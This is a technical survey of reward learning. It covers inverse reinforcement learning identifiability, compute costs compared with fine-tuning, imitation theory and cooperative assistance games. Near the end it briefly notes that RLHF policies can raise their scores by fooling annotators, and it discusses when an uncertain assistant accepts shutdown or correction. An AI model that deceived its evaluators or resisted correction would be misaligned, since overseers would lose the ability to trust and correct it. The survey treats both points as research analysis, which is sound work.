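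Another approach is to accept the ambiguity and choose well despite it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering every reward that fits the data and choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across that set. They observe that most existing methods instead pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. The worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for the intended use. If it is small, the developer can go ahead without knowing the true reward; otherwise, they need more data or have to settle for a weaker guarantee.

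This method gives sensible answers in the earlier cases. When the only ambiguity is one constant per prompt, choosing the better of two replies to the same prompt has a worst-case loss of zero, while comparing replies to different prompts has a worst-case loss as large as the range of possible rewards permits. The method also has a consequence that Lazzati and Metelli find counterintuitive. If the aim is to output a reward function, the safest one may not fit the data. For example, when two candidates fit equally well, the safest choice can lie halfway between them.

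This kind of caution doesn't help an observer who makes no assumptions about the planner. Every reward R then fits the behaviour, as does −R, and the best available strategy is to hedge, as in the coin toss above. Caution becomes useful once other assumptions have narrowed the set of rewards, provided the worst case can be computed. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles a limited task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. Searching all the reward functions that a large network can represent would be much harder.

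### Whether a larger model changes this

None of these theorems depends on the size of a model. Potential shaping applies to a table with ten entries and to a network with a trillion parameters, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that IRL methods can't escape their result "no matter how powerful they become". A larger model can estimate the expert's policy more accurately, which brings a developer closer to the perfect record that the theorems assume. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to deliver good predictions of human behaviour, so he focused on the part of the problem that good predictions leave unsolved.

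A serious counterargument is that people infer each other's goals all the time, even though the theorems rule out doing so without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, since their judgements often agree. Text is full of these judgements, because people apologise, explain what they meant to do, complain about bad advice and correct each other's sums in writing. A model trained on this text can probably identify a rude email as a lapse and the apology that follows as sincere. If developers build the judge from such a model, it may start with roughly the assumptions that the theorems show are needed.

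Under a strict reading of the theorem, statements of regret cannot settle what a person wants, because writing "I regret that email" is also behaviour. A planner that always acts against its reward, paired with the opposite reward, would produce that sentence as easily as it produced the email, and more such statements would not rule it out. Someone therefore has to assume that what people say about their own mistakes is mostly true. Most people would accept this single assumption, and a great deal follows from it. Given the assumption, size plausibly does matter, because a larger model has learned more of what people say about their mistakes and can apply it to more cases. The impossibility result is then a smaller obstacle than it first appears, since the premise it requires may be easy to accept.

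The content of the premise is a bigger worry. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and between people in the same culture. Even one person may answer differently when the order of the questions changes. A model trained on text from many people has absorbed all these views, and which of them ends up in the reward may depend on how the developer phrases an instruction. People also fail to notice some of their own biases, and psychologists described many biases only recently. The assumptions a model learns from text will include people's blind spots as well as their insights.

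Pretrained knowledge seems to help most with the shortage of demonstrations. A judge that already represents courtesy as a concept is more likely to favour a courteous email for its courtesy than for an accident of spelling, so it learns more from each demonstration. However, a stronger model also represents more of the wrong explanations. It may recognise a particular annotator's style or traces of the system that produced the demonstrations, and these features can distinguish expert replies from rollouts just as well.

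The argument is weakest for work that no person can do well. Demonstrators make errors there that nobody has noticed, so no text describes them as errors. A model that has learned what people regard as mistakes therefore has no basis for recognising them. In easier cases, a developer could test the argument directly by planting a known, repeated mistake in a set of demonstrations, inferring a reward with judges of several sizes, and checking whether each judge scores the corrected reply above the demonstrated one. If larger judges increasingly preferred the correction, that would be good evidence that pretrained knowledge supplies a usable model of human error. If they instead learned to reward the mistake more precisely, scale would only be improving imitation of the demonstrators.

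## Computing cost and the expected gain over imitation, in theory

The identifiability theorems do not account for computation, which was the main practical obstacle for early IRL. Newer methods need much less compute, but still far more than supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, so a developer needs some reason to expect a better model.

### The run inside the loop

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe most IRL methods as a game. One player picks a policy π. The other picks a reward function f under which the expert looks as much better than π as possible. Together they solve

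min over π, max over f, of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f),

where π_E is the expert's policy and J(π, f) is the average total reward of π under f. If the policy player can push this difference to zero, the learner does as well as the expert under every reward function in the class, including the true one if the class contains it.

In the classical arrangement, the reward player takes a small step, and the policy player then finds the best policy for the new reward. This means solving a full reinforcement-learning problem after every small step. That was practical in the taxi study because a fast planning method existed for road maps. Most tasks have no such method, so the learner has to find good behaviour by trial and error. Swamy and colleagues consider the arrangement backwards because it turns imitating an expert, a relatively easy problem, into a long series of hard ones.

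For some tasks, a learner provably needs on the order of |A|^T interactions, where |A| is the number of actions and T the number of steps, before its shortfall against the expert drops below half of the best achievable total reward. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the problem with a tree in which reward is high along the leftmost path and low everywhere else. A standard learner has to try every path to discover that the others give low reward. With two choices per step, that means about a million paths at 20 steps and about a billion at 30.

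Text has this same shape, with 128,000 branches at each step instead of two. Language models can still learn because pretraining has already made most of the branches very unlikely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much depends on this head start by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that began with a probability of about 3.5% learned the quotation after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller one that began at about 0.5% never did. When models were rewarded for partial progress, they could learn behaviour that they had almost never produced before. A judge in adversarial IRL can supply such graded rewards, since it may score one wrong answer higher than another. But if it confidently rejects every rollout, the policy gets no useful signal, just like a model that never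 produces the quotation.

### Removing the inner run

Ho and Ermon's adversarial loop takes small alternating steps, so it needs one long reinforcement-learning run instead of hundreds. The small steps don't make exploration easier, because a policy that never reaches good states learns nothing about them. Swamy and colleagues place the method in a family to which their exponential worst case applies.

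Another approach drops the second player and searches over value functions. In text, the reward for a token is Q(s, a) − V(s′), and the maximum-entropy formula turns the same Q into a policy. One network for Q provides both the reward and the policy, so no inner loop is needed. Swamy and colleagues object that Q also depends on how the environment works, so the learner uses samples to learn the environment's rules and then has to subtract them out to get the reward.

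This objection is much weaker for text, because each step only adds a token to the end. Another difficulty is that a language model's raw next-token scores already have the form of Q. At β = 1, the sum of Q − V over the tokens of a demonstration is its log-probability, so raising that sum is supervised fine-tuning. To differ from supervised fine-tuning, a value-function method has to add something, typically a penalty on the implied rewards. Zeng and colleagues report that one such offline method kept its outputs diverse while maximising task performance, so the addition may be worthwhile.

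Swamy and colleagues' own remedy uses something the learner gets for free, the states that the expert passed through. Their first algorithm works backwards:

1. Put the learner in a state from the last step of a demonstration and train it to act well there.
2. Move one step earlier, let the learner choose an action, and let the already trained later policy finish the episode.
3. Train the earlier choice on the result, and repeat until the start of the task.

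The learner never has to reach a promising state on its own. A second algorithm picks the starting step at random and trains a single policy for all steps. For both algorithms, the number of interactions needed per iteration grows as T³|A|²/ε² times the logarithm of the number of policies and rewards under consideration, where ε is the tolerated error. With T = 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of |A| = 128,000, T³|A|² is about 1.6 × 10^19. Nobody could run that many rollouts, but the exponential bound for the same task has more than 5,000 digits.

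The proof assumes that the true reward and the expert's policy belong to the classes being searched, and that the learner can restart from any expert state. Text suits this method unusually well because a language model can continue from a partial demonstration in its prompt, whereas a physical robot can't easily be returned to the middle of a movement. However, many datasets record only the expert's final answer. A model that reasons for a thousand tokens before answering then has no expert states to restart from during its reasoning, where they would be most useful.

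Restarting the learner in the expert's states can also make it less accurate. It gets no practice in the states that its own mistakes lead to, so its shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length. Swamy and colleagues therefore mix expert restarts with ordinary starts. With 25 demonstrations per environment, the learner with mixed starts learned faster than a strong adversarial baseline in four of five simulated control environments. Swamy and colleagues could not prove that training on the mixture keeps the error small from both kinds of start.

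Where restarts are impossible, a learner can still learn from the expert's trajectories. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds them to the learner's stored experience and labels them with high rewards. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) does something similar and also uses the expert's next action to estimate a state's value. This sped up learning considerably on standard simulated-robot tasks.

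### Whether the inverse problem is harder

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) answer with a qualified no. They consider a task with H steps and S states, whose rules the learner doesn't know. Because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal, they estimate the whole set of rewards under which the expert is optimal. Their algorithm needs about H³S²/ε² complete expert demonstrations to reach error ε, ignoring logarithms. This is similar to the known rates for ordinary reinforcement learning from fixed data, apart from a factor of up to S for estimating the whole set at once.

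The algorithm is deliberately pessimistic, lowering the estimated reward where data are scarce so that, with high probability, the estimate never exceeds the true reward. A policy trained on this estimate then has no incentive to seek out unfamiliar states whose rewards would otherwise be overestimated.

If the demonstrations come from another policy, the requirement also grows with a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the behaviour of interest. When the learner sees the expert's actions, Zhao and colleagues also require every action the expert ever takes to have at least some minimum probability. Their lower bounds nearly match the algorithm only when the task has no more states than actions, which is rare.

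This polynomial result is consistent with the exponential one of Swamy and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues state their result in terms of the number of states, S, and a tree with |A| branches per step has about |A|^T states after T steps. A requirement that grows with S² is therefore exponential in the length of a text. Neither theorem predicts how much compute it takes to train a language model, because neither accounts for what the model has already learned. Counting operations gives a more usable figure.

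### An illustrative cost estimate

The estimate below uses a common rule of thumb that a network with N active parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it reads or generates and about 6N for each token it trains on. The model sizes match an experiment in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), which used a generator with 32 billion parameters and a judge with 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. The estimate also uses eight rollouts per prompt, the paper's setting on other tasks. The lengths of 1,000 tokens per rollout and 300 per answer are assumptions. The judge reads only the answers. For each rollout's answer, it also trains on a copy of the reference answer, which makes 16 answers per prompt.

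| Work per prompt | Tokens | Operations per token | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: generate rollouts | 8,000 | 2 × 32 billion | 512 |
| Policy: train on rollouts | 8,000 | 6 × 32 billion | 1,536 |
| Reference model: read rollouts | 8,000 | 2 × 32 billion | 512 |
| Judge: score answers | 2,400 | 2 × 22 billion | 106 |
| Judge: train on answers | 4,800 | 6 × 22 billion | 634 |
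| All of adversarial IRL | | | about 3,300 |
| SFT on one reference answer | 300 | 6 × 32 billion | 58 |

Adversarial IRL takes about 57 times as much compute per prompt as SFT. But reinforcement learning takes 44 times as much even when computing the reward takes negligible compute, as with a program that checks the answer, and the judge adds only about 29% to that. Adversarial IRL takes around 24% more compute than RLHF if the fixed reward model is as large as the judge and also reads only the answers. A laboratory that already does reinforcement learning on its largest model would probably have enough compute to add the judge.

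Longer reasoning increases IRL's compute relative to SFT and reduces the judge's share of it. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens and the same short answers, IRL takes over 450 times as much compute as SFT, and the judge adds just 3% to the compute for reinforcement learning. If the judge had to process the 1,000-token rollouts in full, it would add about 67%. If the demonstrations contained 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for SFT to train on, the ratio of IRL to SFT compute would fall from 57 to 17.

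All these compute requirements are proportional to active parameters, so the judge's share doesn't rise as long as the judge and policy grow in proportion. A judge with as many active parameters as the policy adds 42% to the compute at any size. One with four times as many adds 168%, which would be a lot of extra compute at frontier scale.

The operation count leaves out several factors that usually make IRL compare worse with SFT. SFT processes all the tokens of an answer at once, but in IRL the policy must generate them one at a time, which uses the hardware poorly. The difference in time can therefore be much larger than the difference in operations. Memory use depends on total parameters, including those that are inactive for a given token. At two bytes per parameter, the judge's weights take up 470 gigabytes and the policy's take up 64. Bou and colleagues keep two copies of the judge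 in this experiment, one that trains and one that slowly tracks the first and computes the rewards. The reference model also takes up memory.

Adversarial training can also be unstable. Bou and colleagues skip judge updates when the judge gets too far ahead, but still report large fluctuations. A developer who needs five attempts to find settings that work has used nearly 290 times the compute of one SFT pass. A single attempt can also visit each prompt many times. One of Bou and colleagues' configurations runs for 10,000 steps of 64 prompts on 15,000 examples, or about 43 visits per example. SFT also takes repeated passes and tuning, but each failed attempt uses much less compute.

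### Errors that compound

The traditional argument for using this much computation is that copying breaks down over long tasks. Suppose a learner copies a driver almost perfectly but makes a wrong move once in a thousand steps. The mistake puts the car somewhere the driver never went, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover, and the learner keeps making mistakes. Over 100 steps worth one point each, the learner loses about 5 points on average if a mistake forfeits every point from then on, but only 0.1 if it forfeits just that step's point. In general, the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps when errors compound, and only in proportion to the number of steps when they don't.

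An IRL learner runs its own policy during training, so it encounters the consequences of its mistakes and can learn which ones matter. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, in which the agent scores as long as it stays in the top two and the expert always keeps to the middle. Suppose the learner sometimes drops a row at the second step. If it copies the expert, it stays in the middle row at the first step, and the drop then takes it out of the scoring area. A learner that sees how its own episodes end, and has a reward to judge them by, departs from the demonstrations and moves to the top row first, so that it still scores if it drops a row.

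In a later paper, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that this argument applies to text, because a language model normally can't take back a token. Their objection seems right for a short email, but it is less convincing for a reasoning model, which can write that the last line was wrong and redo it, or for a coding agent that can fix a failing test.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenges the basis for expecting a gain over imitation. The classical analysis bounds the imitation learner's shortfall in reward by a multiple of RH log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, H the number of steps, R the largest possible total reward and |Π| the number of candidate policies. The paper shows that the H disappears for a deterministic expert if the learner minimises the logarithmic loss, as SFT does. For a task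 of 1,000 steps with a bounded total reward, this better analysis makes the bound a thousand times smaller without changing the training method.

This is because the logarithmic loss adds up over a whole demonstration. A candidate policy that tends to depart from the expert at any point gives the whole demonstration a low probability, and n demonstrations are enough to detect this. The learned policy therefore has only a small probability of departing at all, and each run in which it departs loses at most R in reward.

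Language models fit the favourable case fairly well. They use the same weights at every position. The result depends on this because log|Π| would grow with H if each step had a separate policy. Giving the whole reply a single bounded score keeps R fixed. When rewards instead accumulate at every step and the expert acts randomly, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner that copied the expert did no worse on longer tasks. Their simplified language experiments mostly agreed, with some complications.

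They also prove that online imitation, in which the expert labels the states the learner visits, can't improve on this without further assumptions about the policies. An IRL learner also generates its own rollouts but gets no expert labels for them, so its advantage has to come from an assumption about the reward.

The reply holds only if the candidate policies include the expert's (realizability) and the learner minimises the loss exactly. Zeng and colleagues point out that exact minimisation isn't possible for neural networks, and they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance.

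### When a detour through a reward pays

Swamy and colleagues' 2025 paper begins with a puzzle about RLHF that also applies to IRL. Two-stage methods, which fit a reward and then train the policy to maximise it, usually beat methods that fit the policy to the same data directly. This is puzzling because the reward model contains no information beyond its training data, and rollouts from the policy add no human judgement.

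They first prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. A policy implies a reward for each reply, which is the reply's log-probability. The equivalence holds for RLHF with an entropy bonus if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that policies imply and both stages optimise perfectly. With a reference model, RLHF gives the same result as direct preference optimisation, provided that the best policy lies within the policy class.

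Swamy and colleagues have a related result for SPIN, a training method that treats each demonstration as better than one of the model's own rollouts, much as a judge does. They show that a version of SPIN with a linear loss makes the same updates as SFT on average. This is because the extra rollout term amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every reply, which gives the policy nothing to learn from. An adversarial method that scores replies only by the policy's own log-probabilities can therefore use 57 times the computation and get the same result as SFT.

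Real training doesn't behave this way, even when the conditions look close to ideal. The paper compares direct and two-stage training on summarisation, using the same data, optimiser and starting model, and reward models of the same architecture apart from one added layer. In the two-stage version, the model generates 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the best and worst. The two-stage version performed clearly better. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for the rollouts barely changed the result, which counts against the idea that sampling itself helps.

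The explanation they favour is that checking can be easier to learn than doing. A learner can recognise a good route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze it must know the right turn at every junction. If training finds simple functions first, a network needs less data to learn the checker than to learn the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then converts the checker into a policy, searching only policies that are good according to some simple checker, whereas SFT has to search through all policies.

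Two further experiments tested this explanation by removing the gap in difficulty between checking a summary and writing one. When the task was to write two-word summaries, two-stage training gained about one percentage point at best. It gained nothing when the reward was word overlap with a hidden human summary, because checking then requires the same text that the model should write. Both results fit the explanation, but the first would also fit if the gains came from reducing compounding errors, since a two-word summary is too short for errors to compound. In the second experiment, the reward model may have failed to learn a reward that depends on unseen text.

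The paper also reports that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as a large one. That suggests checking summaries is easy, although Bou and colleagues found that larger judges did better on reasoning tasks.

On this account, the value-function methods that save compute by fitting Q directly, without an inner reinforcement learning run, may also lose the statistical advantage that made the reward worth learning. Swamy and colleagues point out that computing a policy from a reward takes reinforcement learning, while computing it from Q takes only a normalisation. Learning Q is therefore about as hard as learning the policy.

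A preference for simple rewards helps only if the simple reward that training finds is a good one. With demonstrations, the simplest difference between the expert's answers and the model's may be length or punctuation. Once the policy matches the expert on that feature, the judge has to rely on other differences, but no theorem here guarantees that those are the important ones.

### When the model can't copy the expert

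Theory from 2026 emphasizes realizability, meaning whether the student model can represent the expert. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) created experts by training copies of the student's base model with reinforcement learning, so that the student could certainly represent them. On a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, SFT on the expert's outputs matched the expert. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and the expert supplies its probabilities for them, brought no gain in accuracy or speed. This confirms Foster and colleagues' prediction and suggests that imperfect optimisation did little harm in these cases. SFT fell well short when the demonstrations came from a source outside the student's model family, such as the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

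Zhang and colleagues trace part of this failure to the data. If an expert solves 99% of problems with a compressed argument that the student can't reproduce and 1% with a slow method that it can, a thousand demonstrations contain about ten useful ones, and SFT trains mostly on the rest. A student that writes its own answers and gets a score for each can settle on the slow method. Zhang and colleagues prove that online imitation can work in this situation if the expert's signal agrees with the true reward or differs from it only on answers that the student couldn't produce.

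Zhang and colleagues show the advantage in a setting with only one step, but they treat an entire reply as one action, so that step can be a thousand-token proof. Swamy and colleagues count each token as a step, so the one-step result need not contradict the two-word experiment. The newer result does rule out compounding errors as the only reason to train on rollouts.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing value functions. An expert's policy includes arbitrary habits, such as a preference for one of two equally good words. The expert's value function need not reflect these habits, because it measures only how well things go after each choice. The paper gives an algorithm that matches the expert whenever the student can represent that value function, even if the student can't represent the policy. In simulated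 control tasks, the algorithm's advantage was largest when the student's network was much smaller than the expert's.

Their negative results bear more directly on IRL. A student that can represent the true reward, but not necessarily the value function, has no general guarantee in tasks of more than one step. This qualifies the argument from easy checking, because even a simple reward may require a complicated value function to judge which half-finished answers are promising. They also prove that the algorithm's advantage depends on asking the expert what to do in states that the student has reached. In the worst case, a method that has only a fixed set of demonstrations needs a number of them that grows with either the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy.

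Ordinary IRL doesn't query the expert during training, so neither paper's positive result covers it. Zhang and colleagues note that IRL has guarantees for students that can't represent the expert, but these usually assume that the true reward belongs to a known, finite class. A company that distils a large model into a small one can query the large model as often as it likes, so on-policy distillation is the obvious alternative to IRL. The developer of the strongest model would instead have to ask people to take over half-written answers, perhaps thousands of times, and they may not know how to continue a line of reasoning they would never have started.

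A larger model can represent more experts, which on this theory reduces the benefit of anything beyond SFT. The exception is tasks where the demonstrations leave out the expert's reasoning. A physician's written advice, for example, may be easy to recognise as good but hard to produce in one go, and a larger model won't necessarily learn to produce it by copying the final text. A reward on the finished advice lets the model work out its own reasoning, which is probably the best theoretical reason to try IRL on models that reason before they answer.

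## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a formal problem

In an assistance game, the person can still correct the machine while it works, so the machine has to decide how much to learn about the goal before acting on it.

### The rules of the game

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) worked out an early version of this problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. A person begins with one goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions, but not the goal. The two take turns, and either may do nothing. Rewards are measured from the person's point of view. The person follows a fixed policy that depends on the state and the goal, and it may not be a good one.

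Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player. Their game has these parts:

- a set of states S, and probabilities for the next state given the current one and both players' actions;
- a set of actions A_H for the human and another, A_R, for the machine;
- a set Θ of possible goals, of which one, θ, is the true goal;
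- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), whose value goes to both players;
- a prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and a discount factor.

θ is drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes expected total reward.

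The shared reward avoids a failure of plain IRL. A robot that watches its owner drink coffee every morning could infer a reward for drinking coffee and then try to drink coffee itself. In the game, θ describes what the owner wants, and the robot receives the same reward as the owner.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also gives the human a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a person who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two items. The machine watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignores the machine makes two staples. The machine then infers that the person prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, the machine makes 50 of each, worth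 50.

In the best joint solution, making two staples yields a total reward of 92(1 − θ), and the mixed choice yields 51. The person should therefore choose the mixture whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas the isolated expert would choose it only when θ is exactly one half. Standard IRL is the machine's best response to the isolated expert, but a person working with a machine that runs IRL can do better by acting differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach the machine rather than ones that score well.

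### Planning with a belief

If the human follows a fixed policy, the human becomes part of the environment, and only the machine has decisions left to make. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. Here the hidden part is θ. The machine keeps a belief b, a probability for each possible goal, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each human action:

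new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ).

The human model π_H determines what the assistant infers from each human action. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clean up a folder, which could mean sorting the files or deleting the old ones, and the assistant gives sorting a probability of 60%. The user then opens a file. If π_H assigns this action a probability of 75% when the user wants sorting and 25% when the user wants deletion, the assistant's probability for sorting rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

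The same belief determines whether the assistant should ask a question. Suppose its reward is 1 for doing what the user meant and 0 otherwise, and we subtract 0.1 for the user's time if it asks. If the assistant is 60% confident that it knows what the user meant, acting at once has an expected reward of 0.6. Asking has a reward of 0.9 if the user answers correctly, so the assistant should ask. At 95% confidence, acting has an expected reward of 0.95, so it should act without asking. The threshold is 90%. If the wrong choice loses 5 points instead, which seems fairer for deleted files, the threshold rises to about 98%. The rule for when to ask follows from the reward and the belief, so nobody has to program it.

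When the assistant stops asking also depends on its model of the human, which can be wrong. If users give the wrong answer one time in five, asking is worth only 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the assistant should stop asking at a belief of 70%. An assistant that assumes every answer is correct keeps asking up to 90%. At a belief of 80%, it asks, follows the answer and averages 0.7, when acting at once would average 0.8.

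### Why larger games are hard

With two goals and one question, the calculation is short. With many goals, the assistant's belief about the person's goal has almost as many dimensions as there are goals, and each action can change what the assistant will learn later. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, even when actions have deterministic effects and the person's policy is known. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and researchers generally expect the hardest instances to take exponential time.

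But the proof uses games in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the episode is over, which Fern and colleagues call "quite pathological" compared with realistic assistance. They also study a milder class of problems, such as offering shortcuts to folders, in which the person is competent, always accepts a helpful suggestion, and loses nothing when a suggestion is useless. In this class, a simple short-sighted rule of suggesting whatever would suit the largest share of the remaining goals works well. Every rejected suggestion removes at least half of the remaining probability, so with a million equally likely goals, the person rejects fewer than 20 suggestions in an episode.

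Exact planning remains PSPACE-complete even in this class if the environment is random, so the gain comes from accepting a small, known loss. The bound is on the number of mistakes, not computing time, and the rule still has to sum probability over all the remaining goals. The guarantee does not cover suggestions that do real harm, such as deleting the wrong files.

Planning becomes harder again when the human teaches, because the human's behaviour then depends on what the machine will do with the information. Finding the best joint policies for teams whose members each hold private information is NEXP-complete, which puts it in a still harder class. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that assistance games are easier than that because only θ is private. An imaginary coordinator can plan for both players using a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| states, and the best policies need only the current state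 and the machine's belief. But at each step the coordinator must pick an action for the machine and a rule that gives the human's action for every possible goal. There are |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| such combinations.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed the exponential term by modifying the Bellman update, the step in which a planner calculates the value of acting now from the values of later states. At that step, the planner already has the machine's intended reply to each human action, so it can calculate what a human with each goal would do instead of searching through all the rules. This reduces the choice at each step to |A_R| actions, and the solution remains optimal.

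Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game in which a person wants one of several recipes and can't say which. With two ingredients, each player has three actions: add either one or do nothing. For three recipes, the old method has to consider 81 combinations and the new one 3. They report that the old method took 395 seconds and the new one 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With a third ingredient, the old method did not finish within two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

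The update also works for imperfect humans, as long as their choices depend on how good each action is given the machine's plan, as in the maximum-entropy formula. But the machine still has to plan over beliefs, which Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, regard as too slow to do while a person waits.

### The 63% limit

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., July 2026) settled how well efficient algorithms can do in a simpler, repeated game. In each of T rounds, the human sees a goal θ_t and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, then acts. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1. There are N possible goals, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions.

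The human's policy assigns an action to each goal, and the assistant's policy assigns a reply to each human action. With N goals, M_H human actions and M_A assistant replies, there are M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. With 10 goals and 5 actions for each player, there are 5^15 pairs, or about 31 billion. With 20 goals and 10 actions for each player, there are 10^30.

The measure of success is α-assistance regret:

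α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight) − (total reward actually earned).

If the two players' total shortfall from α times the best pair's reward grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, they eventually earn at least a fraction α of the best pair's reward per round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, in time polynomial in N, M_H, M_A and T. If the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the players are guaranteed to eventually average at least about 0.57.

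The fraction comes from a covering problem. Suppose a user has three buttons and a hundred possible needs, and each of the assistant's actions serves some of those needs. The players do best by assigning the buttons to the three actions that together serve the most needs. Finding the best three can require checking a huge number of combinations, but a greedy method is quick. It takes the action that serves the most needs, then repeatedly adds the one that serves the most new needs until every button has an action. With k buttons, each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum, so at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left. That limit is about 30% for three buttons and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of buttons grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that every game of the kind they study has the same diminishing returns.

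The two learners run separately. The human's algorithm plans for both players but rarely changes its policy, which gives the assistant time to find good replies by trial and error. Total regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so making the average regret ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new assistant policy through a string of actions, total regret grows roughly as the square root of T, and the same reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds.

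No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomised algorithm never wrongly answers yes and, when the correct answer is yes, gives it with reasonable probability. If RP equalled NP, such algorithms would exist for thousands of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The proof turns any covering problem into an assistance game, so an assistant that reliably did better than 63% would also solve covering problems known to be NP-hard.

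### What the limit means for neural networks

The limit also applies to neural networks, since a network trained in a reasonable time is an efficient algorithm. Unless RP = NP, no efficient training method for assistants, at any scale, can guarantee more than 63% of the optimum in all games of this kind. But the limit concerns the worst game, so a network could still reach 99% of the optimum on every task that users actually bring, just as delivery firms plan good routes although the general routing problem is NP-hard. The Minecraft assistant AssistanceZero, covered in a later section, aims for good performance in practice by combining a network with search.

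Language also weakens the hardness argument. The covering problem is hard when the human has fewer signals than needs. A user who can effortlessly type a distinct sentence for each need doesn't have to choose which needs to leave out. But signals become scarce again when the goal is large, such as everything a programmer cares about in a codebase, because few users will write all of that down.

The positive result doesn't apply to language models either. Its running time is polynomial in the number of actions, which is too slow when every possible reply counts as an action. A network has to generalise to replies it has never tried, and the 63% guarantee doesn't cover that. The theorem also assumes that each round consists of one action from each side and that the assistant observes the reward after every round, which a real assistant often can't. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open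 the case of long interactions with one fixed goal, which is the relevant one for an agent that spends a day on a task.

They also assume that nature fixes the sequence of goals in advance. If the goals can depend on the players' past behaviour, regret must grow in proportion to T in some games. With three goals and two signals, the unavoidable loss can be a sixth of a point per round. Real users do change their requests after seeing what an assistant does, though rarely in the most damaging way possible.

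### The safety case

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. RLHF scores a policy on whether annotators approve of its output, so the policy can raise its score by fooling them. Training on single replies also gives it little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the score depends on the user's actual reward parameters, θ, so persuading the user that a bad job is a good one does not raise it. The assistant therefore has a reason to ask what the user wants and to do the parts of the task the user isn't already doing.

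This describes the ideal game. To compute a score from θ, developers must know θ during training, so they need simulated users whose goals they have written down or sampled. If those goals leave out something real users care about, the assistant still gains nothing by deceiving anyone, but it may neglect that thing.

The most important claim is that a machine uncertain about its reward can have reason to accept correction. Suppose an assistant has a plan that it believes will help the user (worth 1) with probability p and harm the user (worth −1) otherwise, while doing nothing is worth 0. Going ahead is worth 2p − 1. If the user knows which case it is and can stop the plan, letting the user decide is worth p, because the harmful plan never runs. Deferring therefore adds 1 − p compared with going ahead, which is never negative. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*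 (2020) describes the general effect, in which a machine with the right kind of uncertainty about its reward treats an attempt to shut it down as evidence that shutting down serves its goal.

### When deference runs out

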